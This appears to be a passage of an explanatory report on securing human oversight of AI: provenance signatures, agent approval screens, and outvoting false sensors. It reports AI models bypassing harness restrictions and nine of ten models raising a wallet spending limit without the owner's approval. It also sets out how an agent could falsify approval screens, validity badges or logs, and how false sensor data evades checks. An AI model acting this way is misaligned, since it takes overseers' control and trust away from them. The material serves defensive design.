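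A *watermark* is a hidden signal in the content itself. In a simple version, software brightens about half the pixels by one step and darkens the rest by one step, following a secret pattern. To detect the watermark, a decoder subtracts the average brightness, adds up the pixels that should be brighter and subtracts those that should be darker. In a picture of a million pixels, the watermark contributes 1,000,000 to this total. If the pixels typically differ from the average by 50 steps, the picture contributes only about

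$$50\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=50{,}000$$

in either direction, because its light and dark areas mostly cancel out. The watermark therefore stands out clearly, even though nobody can see it. Current systems often use neural networks to hide a signal that also survives cropping and compression.

But people can remove watermarks. Young and colleagues cite attacks that remove them almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and find that AI editing can destroy even robust ones. Attackers can also forge a watermark by copying it from one picture to another. The decoder then finds a valid identification number, but it belongs to the first picture. A public decoder makes both attacks easier, because an attacker can keep altering a picture and testing it until the decoder gives the desired result.

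A *fingerprint* is a "soft" hash that software computes from a picture, without adding anything to the file, and looks up in a database. The hash stays the same when the picture changes only slightly. For example, the software might shrink the picture to an 8-by-8 grid and record whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so a person should check important matches. The method finds only pictures already in the database.

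The table shows what typically happens to a picture that starts with all three.

| What somebody does to the picture | Signed manifest | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the file exactly | Valid | Survives | Matches |
| Deletes the manifest | Missing | Survives | Matches |
| Takes a screenshot | Missing | Usually survives | Usually matches |
| Changes a gauge reading from 3 to 8 | Hash check fails | Usually survives | Usually matches |
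| Has an AI model redraw it | Missing | Often lost | May match |

For an overseer, the most worrying case is the picture of the gauge with one digit changed. The watermark and fingerprint can still link it to a genuine original, because both are designed to tolerate small changes. Only the ordinary "hard" hash no longer matches after the edit.

### Twenty combinations out of sixty

Young and colleagues examined what happens when a checker uses all three methods together. They assumed an online service had created and signed the file and stored its manifest, watermark number and fingerprint in linked databases. The manifest can give three results, and the watermark and fingerprint can each give five, including an error. Of the 75 possible combinations, they list 60 that could arise from attacks, ordinary edits or faults.

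Only 20 of these justify high confidence. In 16, the file has a valid manifest whose hash matches. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the picture. All 20 depend on an exact hash match, and a fingerprint is never enough without one.

The combinations are not equally common, so these figures do not mean that a third of pictures can be verified. Most pictures today have none of the three signals. The watermark route also fails if a website removes the manifest and then compresses the picture again, because compression changes the hash.

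Young and colleagues recommend that tools for the public show only high-confidence results. Someone who reads "watermark found: made with AI" may not realise that the watermark could be forged or that the AI might have changed only a tiny part of the picture. Young and colleagues would still give weaker signals to forensic investigators, who can weigh them against other evidence. An organisation that oversees AI could likewise show only high-confidence results to the person deciding whether to restart the pump, and show everything to an investigator with more time.

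### A true label on a genuine photograph

Some attacks mislead people without forging a signature. Young and colleagues use the term *reversal attack* for an attack that makes genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine.

In their first example, an attacker takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change, such as erasing a small detail in the background. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture and adds a watermark. If a website reduces this record to "AI-generated or modified", viewers may dismiss everything the photograph shows, even though the label is accurate. The operator of a robot that injured somebody could use this method to discredit a genuine photograph of the injury. The benefit of having real evidence dismissed as fake is called the liar's dividend.

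The proposed remedy is to show more detail. If the checker displays the original photograph and marks the edited area, viewers can see that the AI changed a patch of wall and not the injured person. This works only if the editing tool recorded the change accurately and the website kept the record. Young and colleagues therefore want platforms to let users download the complete manifest.

An attacker can also discredit a genuine photograph without editing it. The attacker gives the photograph to an image generator, asks for something very similar, and publishes the copy. A detector correctly identifies the copy as synthetic, and the attacker cites this as evidence against the original. A signature on the original helps because the photographer can show it in reply. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the human rights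 group WITNESS began building tools for verified capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake.

The reverse attack makes a synthetic picture look genuine. The attacker removes the marks from an AI-generated picture and signs it again with a stolen certificate, adding a statement that a camera took it. A checker can reject the picture if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. Until then, even a careful checker may accept it.

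### Why an offline camera is not enough

Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional camera or recorder working offline can't support high confidence in a recording's provenance. The owner of a device that signs files may control both its software and its key, whereas a cloud service's operator controls the software and protects the key.

On most personal computers, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware can stop a thief from copying the private key but often can't stop the wrong program from using it. A modified program could therefore put a false statement in the manifest and have the genuine key sign it. An AI agent with administrator rights could do the same, and present a fabricated screenshot of its work with a signature from the computer it was working on.

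Young and colleagues recommend that a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that the main operating system can't alter, write and sign the manifest. The path from the sensor to the enclave also needs protection, or an attacker could feed the enclave a generated picture. Young and colleagues consider this fairly achievable on phones and much harder on personal computers. They also want it to be widely available, because many photographs of dangerous events come from places without a reliable internet connection.

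In 2025, soon after Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera, Adam Horshack, who owned two of the cameras, found a flaw that let him obtain a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated one, not a photograph of it on a screen. Nikon suspended the service and then sent users a notice, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, saying that it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

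Images signed with a certificate stay in circulation after it is revoked. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites continued to accept Horshack's images. A checker has to learn about a revocation and then decide how to treat files signed earlier. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source tools for the standard, explains that a trusted time stamp can show that a certificate was valid when a file was signed, even if its issuer later revoked it. Genuine photographs can therefore still be verified after a certificate expires. But if the camera was faulty from the start, a forgery time-stamped before the revocation could also pass the check.

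Provenance checks have also failed for phones. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated picture that a checking site accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app had the highest security rating that C2PA then defined. Seven months earlier, Young and colleagues had written that current phones were well protected against tampering by their owners.

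Apple's system can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor, which would spare honest users the kind of mass revocation that Nikon needed. But someone has to discover the forgery first, and an attacker gains more from using an unreported flaw when an overseer's decision depends more heavily on one signed picture.

### Cameras and platforms

By early 2026, Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony offered C2PA signing on some camera models, and Google offered it on the Pixel 10. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that Sony opened its verification service to individual photographers in December. Apple's new phones use the company's own system.

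Viewers may never see a file's provenance information. Young and colleagues posted a signed AI-generated picture on several platforms in February 2026. LinkedIn showed the C2PA symbol automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the uploader chose to add one, which a dishonest uploader would not do.

Low adoption also limits what an overseer can infer from a missing signature. In the earlier workplace example, 10 per cent of photographs are fake and forgers get a signature on 1 fake in 100. If only 2 per cent of genuine photographs are signed, an unsigned photograph still has about a 10 per cent chance of being fake. If 90 per cent of genuine photographs are signed, that chance rises to 52 per cent. Wider adoption therefore makes a missing signature more informative, but it also casts doubt on honest people with older cameras. Young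 and colleagues warn about this effect, particularly for witnesses to human rights abuses who have no signing device.

### Marking laws

The EU's marking rules already apply, unlike the AI Act's rules on human oversight. Providers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (European Commission, 2026) gives the start date as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also tell viewers that they have done so.

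A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with the EU AI Act's marking rules. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the code generally expects providers to use several layers of marking, which is consistent with Young and colleagues' finding that any single method can fail. But the common technical standards for marking and detection are unfinished, according to *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The rules exempt AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter its input.

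California's AI Transparency Act goes further by covering cameras and platforms. Under the timetable Young and colleagues described in January 2026, providers of generative AI had to include hidden disclosures from August 2026. Large platforms must detect, keep and display provenance data from January 2027. Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state must offer users a provenance option from 2028.

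The California law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues reply that beginners can already remove visible marks and that skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. They also worry that platforms might display any data in a "widely adopted" format, including the unsigned dates and camera names in ordinary photo files. Anyone can edit these fields, so an old photograph of a working valve could appear with today's date.

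China has required AI services to label potentially misleading synthetic content since 2023, and it forbids people from deleting or hiding the labels. More detailed rules followed in September 2025, requiring visible labels on many kinds of content and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

These laws mainly help an overseer identify content from companies that comply. Someone who wants to forge evidence can use an open model that adds no mark, or try to remove the mark, so an unmarked picture may still be synthetic.

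### Recordings in court

US federal courts require little proof that a recording is authentic before a jury can see it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Rule 902 lets a qualified person certify that a digital copy is authentic, usually by comparing hashes. As with C2PA, the comparison shows that the copy matches the original but not that the original is genuine.

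The federal judiciary's evidence committee has worked on two rule changes. One is proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, such as a program's analysis of an accident. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. Under the usual rule-making timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

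The other draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. A party claiming that AI had fabricated a recording would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the committee held this draft in reserve and did not publish it for comment.

The two-step approach in Rule 901(c) would limit the liar's dividend, because merely saying "it could be AI" would not trigger the higher standard. An organisation could use a similar rule when an operator disputes footage of its own system.

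### Who checks the badge?

An overseer relies on a badge that software draws on the screen, rather than computing hashes by hand. Young and colleagues point out that a forger can paste the C2PA symbol onto a picture that has no manifest. Clicking a genuine badge normally opens the details, but only if the program displaying it works properly.

Malicious software can also intercept the answer from a checker that works correctly and change "invalid" to "valid". Young and colleagues worry less about owners who tamper with checkers on their own devices, since those owners would only be deceiving themselves. That reasoning doesn't apply to an overseer whose computer also runs the AI agent they are judging. If the agent can change what the browser displays, it can also change the validity badge. Checking the file on another device avoids this, but the overseer has to be sure that device's display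 is trustworthy.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added a way to sign live and broadcast video, as Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) explains. In one method, described in the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *VSI/EMSG Validation*, an opening segment carries the full manifest and a set of temporary public keys. Each later segment carries a small signature that the viewer's software checks against those keys, so the viewer doesn't have to wait for the recording to end. A remote worker helping a driverless car could use this to verify that nobody had altered the video on its way from the car.

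A camera's signature would do less for somebody wearing a pass-through headset. The headset corrects, brightens and combines the camera images before displaying them, so the final picture no longer matches anything the camera signed. The headset could sign the final picture, but the wearer would then rely on the same software they wanted to check. No widely used system gives the wearer a signed live view that they can verify independently.

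AI summaries have a similar gap. C2PA manifests can go into PDF and Office files but not into plain text, and paraphrasing can remove a text watermark. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic described in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models under the EU rules. Such a mark can show that an AI wrote a report, but the overseer of an AI agent usually knows that already. The mark can't show whether the report left out a failed test.

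A more useful signature would cover the full log behind the summary. If separate software signed the log as the agent worked, the agent could not later change the log to match its summary without being detected. An auditor could then check the summary against the log, as long as the agent could not choose which actions the software recorded.

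## How can an approver know that the screen shows the real action?

A signed log lets an auditor check afterwards what an agent did. An approver is an overseer whose permission a system needs before it acts, and who usually decides from a description on a screen. The largest cryptocurrency theft on record, which did not involve AI, succeeded because the description shown to the approvers was false.

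On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was moving funds from its offline reserve to a wallet it used for daily business. Transfers from the reserve needed signatures from at least three authorised people. The signers reviewed the request in a web interface called Safe{Wallet}, where it looked like a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they signed gave attackers control of the reserve (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025). The attackers had altered the interface through a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer, and it worked normally except when Bybit used this reserve. Bybit lost about 1.5 billion dollars, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

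Requiring several signatures protects against one careless or dishonest signer. Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said that every signer had seen the correct address and transaction data on the screen, according to the security company CertiK. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside investigators had found no flaw in the contracts that check the signatures. The attackers had obtained three genuine approvals from people who did not know what they were approving.

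Adding approvers would hardly have helped. Suppose each approver notices a wrong transfer 90 per cent of the time when the screen is honest, and their errors are independent. Three approvers would all miss it once in 1,000 attempts. Now suppose that 1 per cent of attacks falsify the screen they share. The chance that an attack gets through becomes

$$0.01+0.99\times0.1^3\approx0.011$$

With ten approvers, the risk is still 0.010. Nearly all of that remaining risk comes from the screen, so adding one approver with a separate view of the request would help more than adding seven who share the same screen.

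Bybit's signers could also have checked the request on their hardware wallets, small devices that hold a signing key and, on some models, display the data to be signed. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an investigator who says they approved without checking the full details there. But those details were mostly long codes, and Rivas and colleagues show that the genuine and false versions looked much alike. Bybit had also signed a legitimate, technically similar request a month earlier.

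### Parameters, description and approval

An action $a$ has true parameters $\theta(a)$, such as the operation, the recipient and the amount. The approver reads a description $\sigma$. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, point out that current confirmation screens for AI agents in web browsers compute

$$\sigma=f(\ell,m)$$

where $\ell$ is a label from the web page and $m$ is text that the AI model wrote. The true parameters don't appear in this formula. If a button says "Save draft", the approver reads a request to save a draft, whatever the button does. Irshad and colleagues want trusted software to compute

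$$\sigma=g(\theta(a),I)$$

instead, where $I$ is the user's original instruction.

The function $g$ must also give different descriptions to different actions. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested a confirmation feature in the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. They found that a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account could produce identical confirmation requests, because the feature passes on whatever text the tool's server supplies.

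An accurate description is useless if the agent can cover it up or show a fake copy with different contents. The description therefore has to appear on a trusted display, a screen that the agent can't write to or imitate.

The approval must then apply to that action and no other. Software can compute a hash of the parameters, like the hash that identifies a signed photograph, and the approver's device can sign it. Before running an action $a'$, the executing software checks that

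$$H(\theta(a'))=H(\theta(a))$$

If the agent has changed the recipient since the approval, the hashes differ and nothing runs.

Security engineers have long called this principle "what you see is what you sign". European payment rules from 2018 apply it to remote payments. The code that authorises a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. An AI agent that prepares a request for approval may also control much of the approver's computer.

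### Three designs from 2026

Irshad and colleagues published the Verifiable Action Card in September 2026. In October, Kodathala and colleagues published Agent Step-Up, and *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) described a phone app called Countersign. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning human approval that an agent can't remove or fake. The designs differ most in how much they assume the agent might control.

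| | Verifiable Action Card | Agent Step-Up | Countersign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Agents that operate a web browser | Agents that use tools such as email and payments | Remote services that require approval |
| What may be hostile | The web page and the model's text | The agent and its whole computer | The agent and its whole computer |
| What must be sound | The browser's own code | A separate gateway computer and the user's phone | The service, the phone's operating system and its secure hardware |
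| Source of the description | The form about to be submitted | The exact tool call | The request sent for approval |
| Where it appears | The browser's own frame, outside the page | A page on the phone | An app on the phone |
| What the approver signs | Nothing, but the browser rechecks the main fields | A hash of the whole call | The request |

The Verifiable Action Card reads the destination, recipient, amount and any file from the form itself just before the browser submits it, and compares them with the user's instruction. A recipient the user never mentioned triggers a warning, and "Deny" is the most prominent button.

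Agent Step-Up sends each tool call through the gateway, which converts the call to a standard form and builds the card from that. The card's title lists every recipient, and the agent's explanation goes in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a hidden recipient. The agent's description mentions only the boss, but the card's title names both recipients.

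Countersign does less to interpret the action. It shows the approver the message that the phone will sign, but Breckenridge and colleagues leave open how the service should word it. If the service sent an unreadable message, the approval would still be secure, but the approver would not be able to tell what they had approved.

### Why the approver needs a separate device

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no approval scheme is secure if everything passes through a computer the agent controls. In their model, the person starts with no secret that the computer lacks, and everything the person knows about the request came through that computer. The agent can work out what the person would send to approve the request and send it instead. The service at the other end would receive the same message either way. A secret such as a password helps only until the person types it into that computer.

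This result means that the Verifiable Action Card can protect against a malicious page or a misled model, but not against an agent that has taken over the computer. How much this limit matters depends on the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly bypassed restrictions in the software that ran them.

They also tested ten models on a commercial cryptocurrency wallet that emailed an approval code to its owner. The models had access to that email account and were asked to pay invoices that together exceeded the spending limit. Nine of the ten raised the limit without the owner's approval in at least one of 20 runs, though nobody had told them to. The wallet's provider now warns users against this arrangement.

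A trusted device is necessary but not always sufficient. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a secure scheme exists exactly when the device has a suitable link to both the person and the service. The link to the person is suitable if the device can either show them something the agent can't read or receive something from them that the agent can't forge. The same condition applies to the link with the service.

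A device with a private screen could show "Pay 50 to Alice" with a fresh code. If the person returns the request and the code together, they must have seen that request on the device. A person who types the whole request on a keypad the agent can't operate doesn't strictly need a trusted display, since what they typed shows what they meant. But most people approve with a button or a fingerprint, which shows that somebody agreed but not what they agreed to. A security key with a button and no screen therefore can't show that the person saw the real request.

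The service also has to know that it is dealing with the real device. Some devices can provide an *attestation*, a statement, traceable to the manufacturer, that the signing key was created inside the device. Ordinary authenticator apps don't meet this requirement, according to Breckenridge and colleagues, because they give the service no such proof.

An attestation can also show that the owner can't copy the key out of the device. An owner who could copy it might give it to the agent to avoid being asked for approval, and later blame the agent for whatever it approved. Breckenridge and colleagues call a scheme *strong* if it rules this out. A strong scheme would give an organisation evidence that a person approved each action, but they acknowledge that it wouldn't show whether the person paid attention.

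### Can a phone be a trusted display?

Countersign meets this definition of strong and needs no special hardware. The phone's maker or operating system vendor vouches for the app and the key, the app blocks other programs from drawing over the approval screen, and the user approves with a fingerprint or face scan. An agent that can tap the phone's screen through software can't supply the fingerprint.

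The display is the weak point because the phone's secure hardware can confirm that the scan succeeded, but not what was on the screen. The approver still relies on the operating system to show the right text. A former Android feature, Android Protected Confirmation, avoided this by having the secure hardware draw the prompt and sign the message together with a hash of what it displayed. It was withdrawn because of low adoption and high maintenance costs. On iPhones, the service also can't check whether the user has removed the operating system's protections. An attestation describes a phone at one moment, so it won't reveal a later compromise.

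Agent Step-Up relies on the phone even more heavily, because it assumes the phone is sound. It uses a passkey, a signing key that the phone unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Passkeys were designed for logging in, and the phone signs whatever the web page sends it without displaying the contents. The page on the phone must therefore show the same action that it sends to be signed.

### Keeping the approved action fixed

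After approval, the Verifiable Action Card records the recipient and the amount, compares them with the data leaving the browser, and stops the action if they differ. This covers payments well but not the text of a message, which could change after the user approved it.

Agent Step-Up stores the whole call and runs that stored version once the user approves it. Any different version the agent sends later has no effect, and each approval works only once. A user can tick "allow similar" for repeated actions, but recipients, accounts and file locations stay fixed, and the permission has a spending cap and an expiry date.

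Many toolkits for building agents lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three mechanisms bound the approval to the action, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change between approval and execution. None of the ten toolkits produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. Google's payment protocol for agents and an approval design from Microsoft did bind the approval properly, so developers have working examples to follow.

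### What the tests and proofs show

Irshad and colleagues tested their card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, with several AI models operating the browser. Attacks succeeded in 78 per cent of trials without confirmation, in 72 per cent with a confirmation based on the button's label, and in none with the card. The models completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks with the card and 80 per cent without confirmation.

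A simple program stood in for the user and refused every action that the card marked as risky. The absence of successful attacks therefore shows that the card marked these attacks correctly, but the study didn't test whether a busy person would heed the warning. If the study's 293 trials were divided evenly among its four conditions, the card faced about 40 attacks, and no successes in 40 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent.

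Kodathala and colleagues also used simulated approvers, but varied how the approvers behaved. When the agent misdescribed its action and the approver saw only that description, attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 3 per cent for an approver who compared Agent Step-Up's card with the task, and the remaining successes were all actions that the rules allowed without asking for approval. The card made no difference for an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, but removing the explanation reduced the rate for that approver to 5 per cent.

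They then gave the same requests to 15 language models, because some products already let a model approve an agent's actions. The models refused 30 per cent of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98 per cent when they saw the card. In the example with the hidden email copy, all 15 approved the request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests when they saw the card, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2 per cent.

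Kodathala and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exist within a given model. It confirmed that an action runs only if the person approved it, assuming that the person decides from the trusted part of the card, nobody else can register the first passkey, and the page on the phone is honest. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The simulation with the credulous approver shows what happens when the first assumption fails.

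The phone itself added almost nothing in these tests. A trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the computer version had no "allow similar" option. But the agent could not tamper with the computer's display in any of the tests, and a separate device is meant to protect against that tampering. The case for the phone therefore depends on proofs like those of Breckenridge and colleagues.

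### Readable signing screens

Even if Bybit's signers had seen an accurate screen, they might not have understood it. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 cryptocurrency users, three quarters of whom had used wallets for more than a year. When asked to sign something, 78 per cent checked the amount and 71 per cent the recipient, but few looked at anything else. Users found the names of operations especially hard to understand. Most (64 per cent) mainly trusted a familiar interface or brand, while 32 per cent relied on verifiable contract data. The altered screen at Bybit would have passed a check of the amount, recipient and interface, since it looked familiar and showed the expected transfer.

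In a second study, 30 people looked at eight simulated signing requests.

| Request | Would sign | Perceived risk (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spending permission | 43% | 2.93 |
| Unlimited spending permission | 40% | 4.33 |
| Suspicious contract | 43% | 2.90 |
| Phishing request | 40% | 3.10 |

People recognised the unlimited permission as dangerous but were almost as willing to sign it as the ordinary one. They rated the suspicious contract no riskier than ordinary spending.

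Qin and Duan then built a decoder that turns signing data into plain language and adds warnings. They gave it to some of 128 participants and gave the others an ordinary wallet screen. Those with the decoder identified risky requests more accurately, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. This is direct evidence that a clearer description helps people, which the tests of the 2026 approval designs can't provide. The study doesn't show that the decoder would resist tampering. If the decoder ran on a compromised computer, its fluent explanations could make a false request more convincing.

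Some requests are hard to put into plain language because the system allows too many kinds of action. The standard meant to make Bybit's requests readable couldn't explain one operation nested inside another. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler contract that only made transfers, so that a small screen could describe every possible request in full. Similarly, an AI agent's request for permission to run any program is harder to check than a request to "send 50 to Alice", even if the screen displays the code accurately.

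Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. A rule that the reserve may send money only to Bybit's own wallets doesn't depend on anyone reading a screen correctly. The check would have to happen before the last signature left the company, because anyone who held enough signatures could submit the transaction. Bybit already had AI software that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but it did not stop the theft.

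### What an accurate card leaves out

A card can correctly show "delete the folder archive-2019" without showing that the folder holds the only copy of last year's safety tests. The parameters describe what the software will do, but the approver has to work out the consequences from their own knowledge. If that knowledge came from the agent's reports, the agent has influenced the decision even though it never altered the card.

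Harm can also come from a combination of steps. Breckenridge and colleagues note that an agent could hold back some approved messages or change their order. Suppose an overseer approves opening one valve and closing another. Both cards are accurate, but if only the first request arrives, there may be a flood. A safer design would put both steps in one request that runs completely or not at all. Agent Step-Up partly addresses the problem of actions split into small pieces. By default, it requires approval again after five actions, or 200 dollars in total, within ten minutes.

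Approving out of habit is a problem for every design. Agent Step-Up asked for approval about 0.75 times per task in ordinary use. At that rate, an agent that did 40 tasks a day would ask 30 times. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the approver would see a harmful one about every 33 days, and few people would still be reading carefully after approving 999 harmless ones.

Asking approvers about fewer actions helps only if the remaining requests cover the important ones. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who became more careless with each request. Attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 62 per cent when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31 per cent, but most of those attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The results depend on how quickly the researchers assumed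 people tire. Limiting the number of requests also helped, but a persistent agent still won approval in about half of the simulations.

The AI may also have shaped what the approver wants. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that their card can't help someone who has been persuaded to order the harmful action. It may even make things slightly worse. Suppose an agent recommends a dishonest supplier, and the user then names that supplier and tells the agent to pay it 500 dollars. Because the recipient and the amount both came from the user, the card treats the payment as low risk and requires only a single tap, even though the agent suggested the supplier.

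### The overseer's software as a target

All three designs add software that somebody has to protect. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions argue more broadly that human oversight creates a new *attack surface*, meaning new points where an attacker can enter or disrupt a system.

They treat oversight like any other computer application and map how data flows between the AI system, its users, the overseers, the overseers' software and their managers. They then consider six standard kinds of threat, including stolen identities, tampering and denial of service. The things to protect include the four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Shutting down the overseer's software, for instance, attacks epistemic access, because the overseer no longer knows what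 the AI is doing. Cutting the network between overseer and AI attacks causal power. Bribery attacks fitting intentions, and coercion attacks self-control. The attacker may be a criminal, a foreign government or the AI system itself, which could obtain an overseer's login details and approve its own actions.

The framework's general goal of protecting the integrity of data and software would cover a falsified approval screen, but the tampering threats it describes in detail concern messages to the AI system and interference with the model, not what the overseer sees. An organisation using it would need to add a list of everyone who can change the approval screen, including outside suppliers. In Bybit's case, that list would have included the developers of Safe{Wallet}. For Agent Step-Up, it would include whoever runs the gateway, which holds the credentials for the actions it carries out.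 Anyone who took over the gateway could act without asking the approver.

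## How many independent channels does an overseer need?

An approver who doubts what a screen shows can check it against a second source, and someone supervising a machine can add a second camera or gauge. How many sources each overseer needs depends on how many could be false at once and what the overseer can do when the sources disagree.

### Outvoting false sensors

Suppose five gauges measure the pressure in one pipe. Three read 6 bar and two read 9. If at most two gauges can be wrong, the pressure must be 6 bar, because a true pressure of 9 would mean that three were wrong. If three could be wrong, either pressure is possible, and no calculation can determine which is correct. An overseer with $p$ sensors measuring the same quantity can be certain of its true value only if fewer than $p/2$ are corrupted.

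Most real sensors measure different things. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a more general result that allows for this. In their model, a system's state, such as the pressures and flows in a plant, changes by a known linear rule, and an attacker can make $q$ of the sensors report anything. The readings reveal the true state if and only if any two possible states would, at some point, give different readings on more than $2q$ sensors.

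To see why, suppose states A and B give different readings on only four sensors, and the attacker controls two of them. The plant is in state A, but the attacker makes those two sensors report what they would in state B. The overseer would receive the same readings if the plant were in state B and the attacker had falsified the other two.

An overseer should count only the sensors that bear on the question. A warehouse may have fifty cameras but only two that show a particular valve. If those two disagree, the other 48 can't show whose footage is false.

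Fawzi and colleagues also prove that, given enough readings over time, almost every linear system reaches the best possible limit, just under half of its sensors. It can do so because a change in one part of such a system eventually affects every sensor. In a warehouse, though, a cracked valve may never change what a camera in another aisle records. The limit for a particular system is also hard to calculate. The straightforward method checks every subset of sensors, and 30 sensors have over a billion subsets.

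The limit describes the worst case. There is always an attack on half the sensors that leaves two possible answers, but a poorly chosen attack may leave only one. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that, under certain conditions, recover the exact state even with more than half the sensors under attack. However, an overseer can't assume that a capable AI will choose its attack poorly.

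Noticing a conflict is easier than resolving it. If all five gauges measure the true pressure, an attacker has to falsify all five to keep them from disagreeing. *PSSE Redux* (2017), a review of methods for estimating the state of power grids, gives the general rule. If any two grid states differ on at least $D$ meters, operators can detect up to $D-1$ false meters but identify only $\lfloor (D-1)/2\rfloor$. For the five gauges, $D$ is five, so an overseer can detect up to four false gauges but identify only two.

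An overseer who can safely stop the machine whenever the gauges disagree therefore needs only one gauge that reads correctly. But this rule causes more unnecessary stops. If each of the five gauges independently fails 5 per cent of the time, at least one is wrong 23 per cent of the time. An attacker who controls a single gauge can also stop the machine at will. The rule doesn't work for a pilot, who can't stop in mid-air and so needs to know which instrument is right.

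When neither stopping nor voting is safe, the overseer can plan for several possible states at once. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes an algorithm that keeps every state that enough sensors support, instead of only the one with the most votes. If three of the five gauges could be false, both 6 and 9 bar remain plausible. The overseer can then look for an action that is safe at either pressure, such as opening a relief valve.

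### Readings that agree and are false

Power companies estimate the state of the grid from many meters and look for readings that don't fit the rest. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, show how an attacker can get past this check, extending a result they first published in 2009. They use a linear model:

$$z=Hx+e$$

Here $x$ is the unknown state of the grid, $z$ is the list of meter readings, $H$ describes how the state determines the readings, and $e$ is the small error in each meter. Software finds the best-fitting state $\hat x$ and raises an alarm if the mismatch $\lVert z-H\hat x\rVert$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose an attacker chooses an error $c$ and adds $Hc$ to the readings:

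$$z+Hc=H(x+c)+e$$

The meters would give exactly these readings if the grid were in the state $x+c$. The estimate shifts by $c$, but the mismatch stays the same, so there is no new alarm.

A small example has two unknowns, $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, and three meters. The third measures the difference between the unknowns.

| Situation | Meter 1 ($x_1$) | Meter 2 ($x_2$) | Meter 3 ($x_1-x_2$) | Do they fit? |
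|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Meter 1 is faulty | 5 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Attack with $c=(2,0)$ | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |

This attack falsifies two of the three meters, but in a large grid an attacker may need to falsify only a tiny minority. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and found that changing one chosen part of the estimate usually required falsifying only ten. Each part of a grid affects few meters, so few accurate readings conflict with the false estimate.

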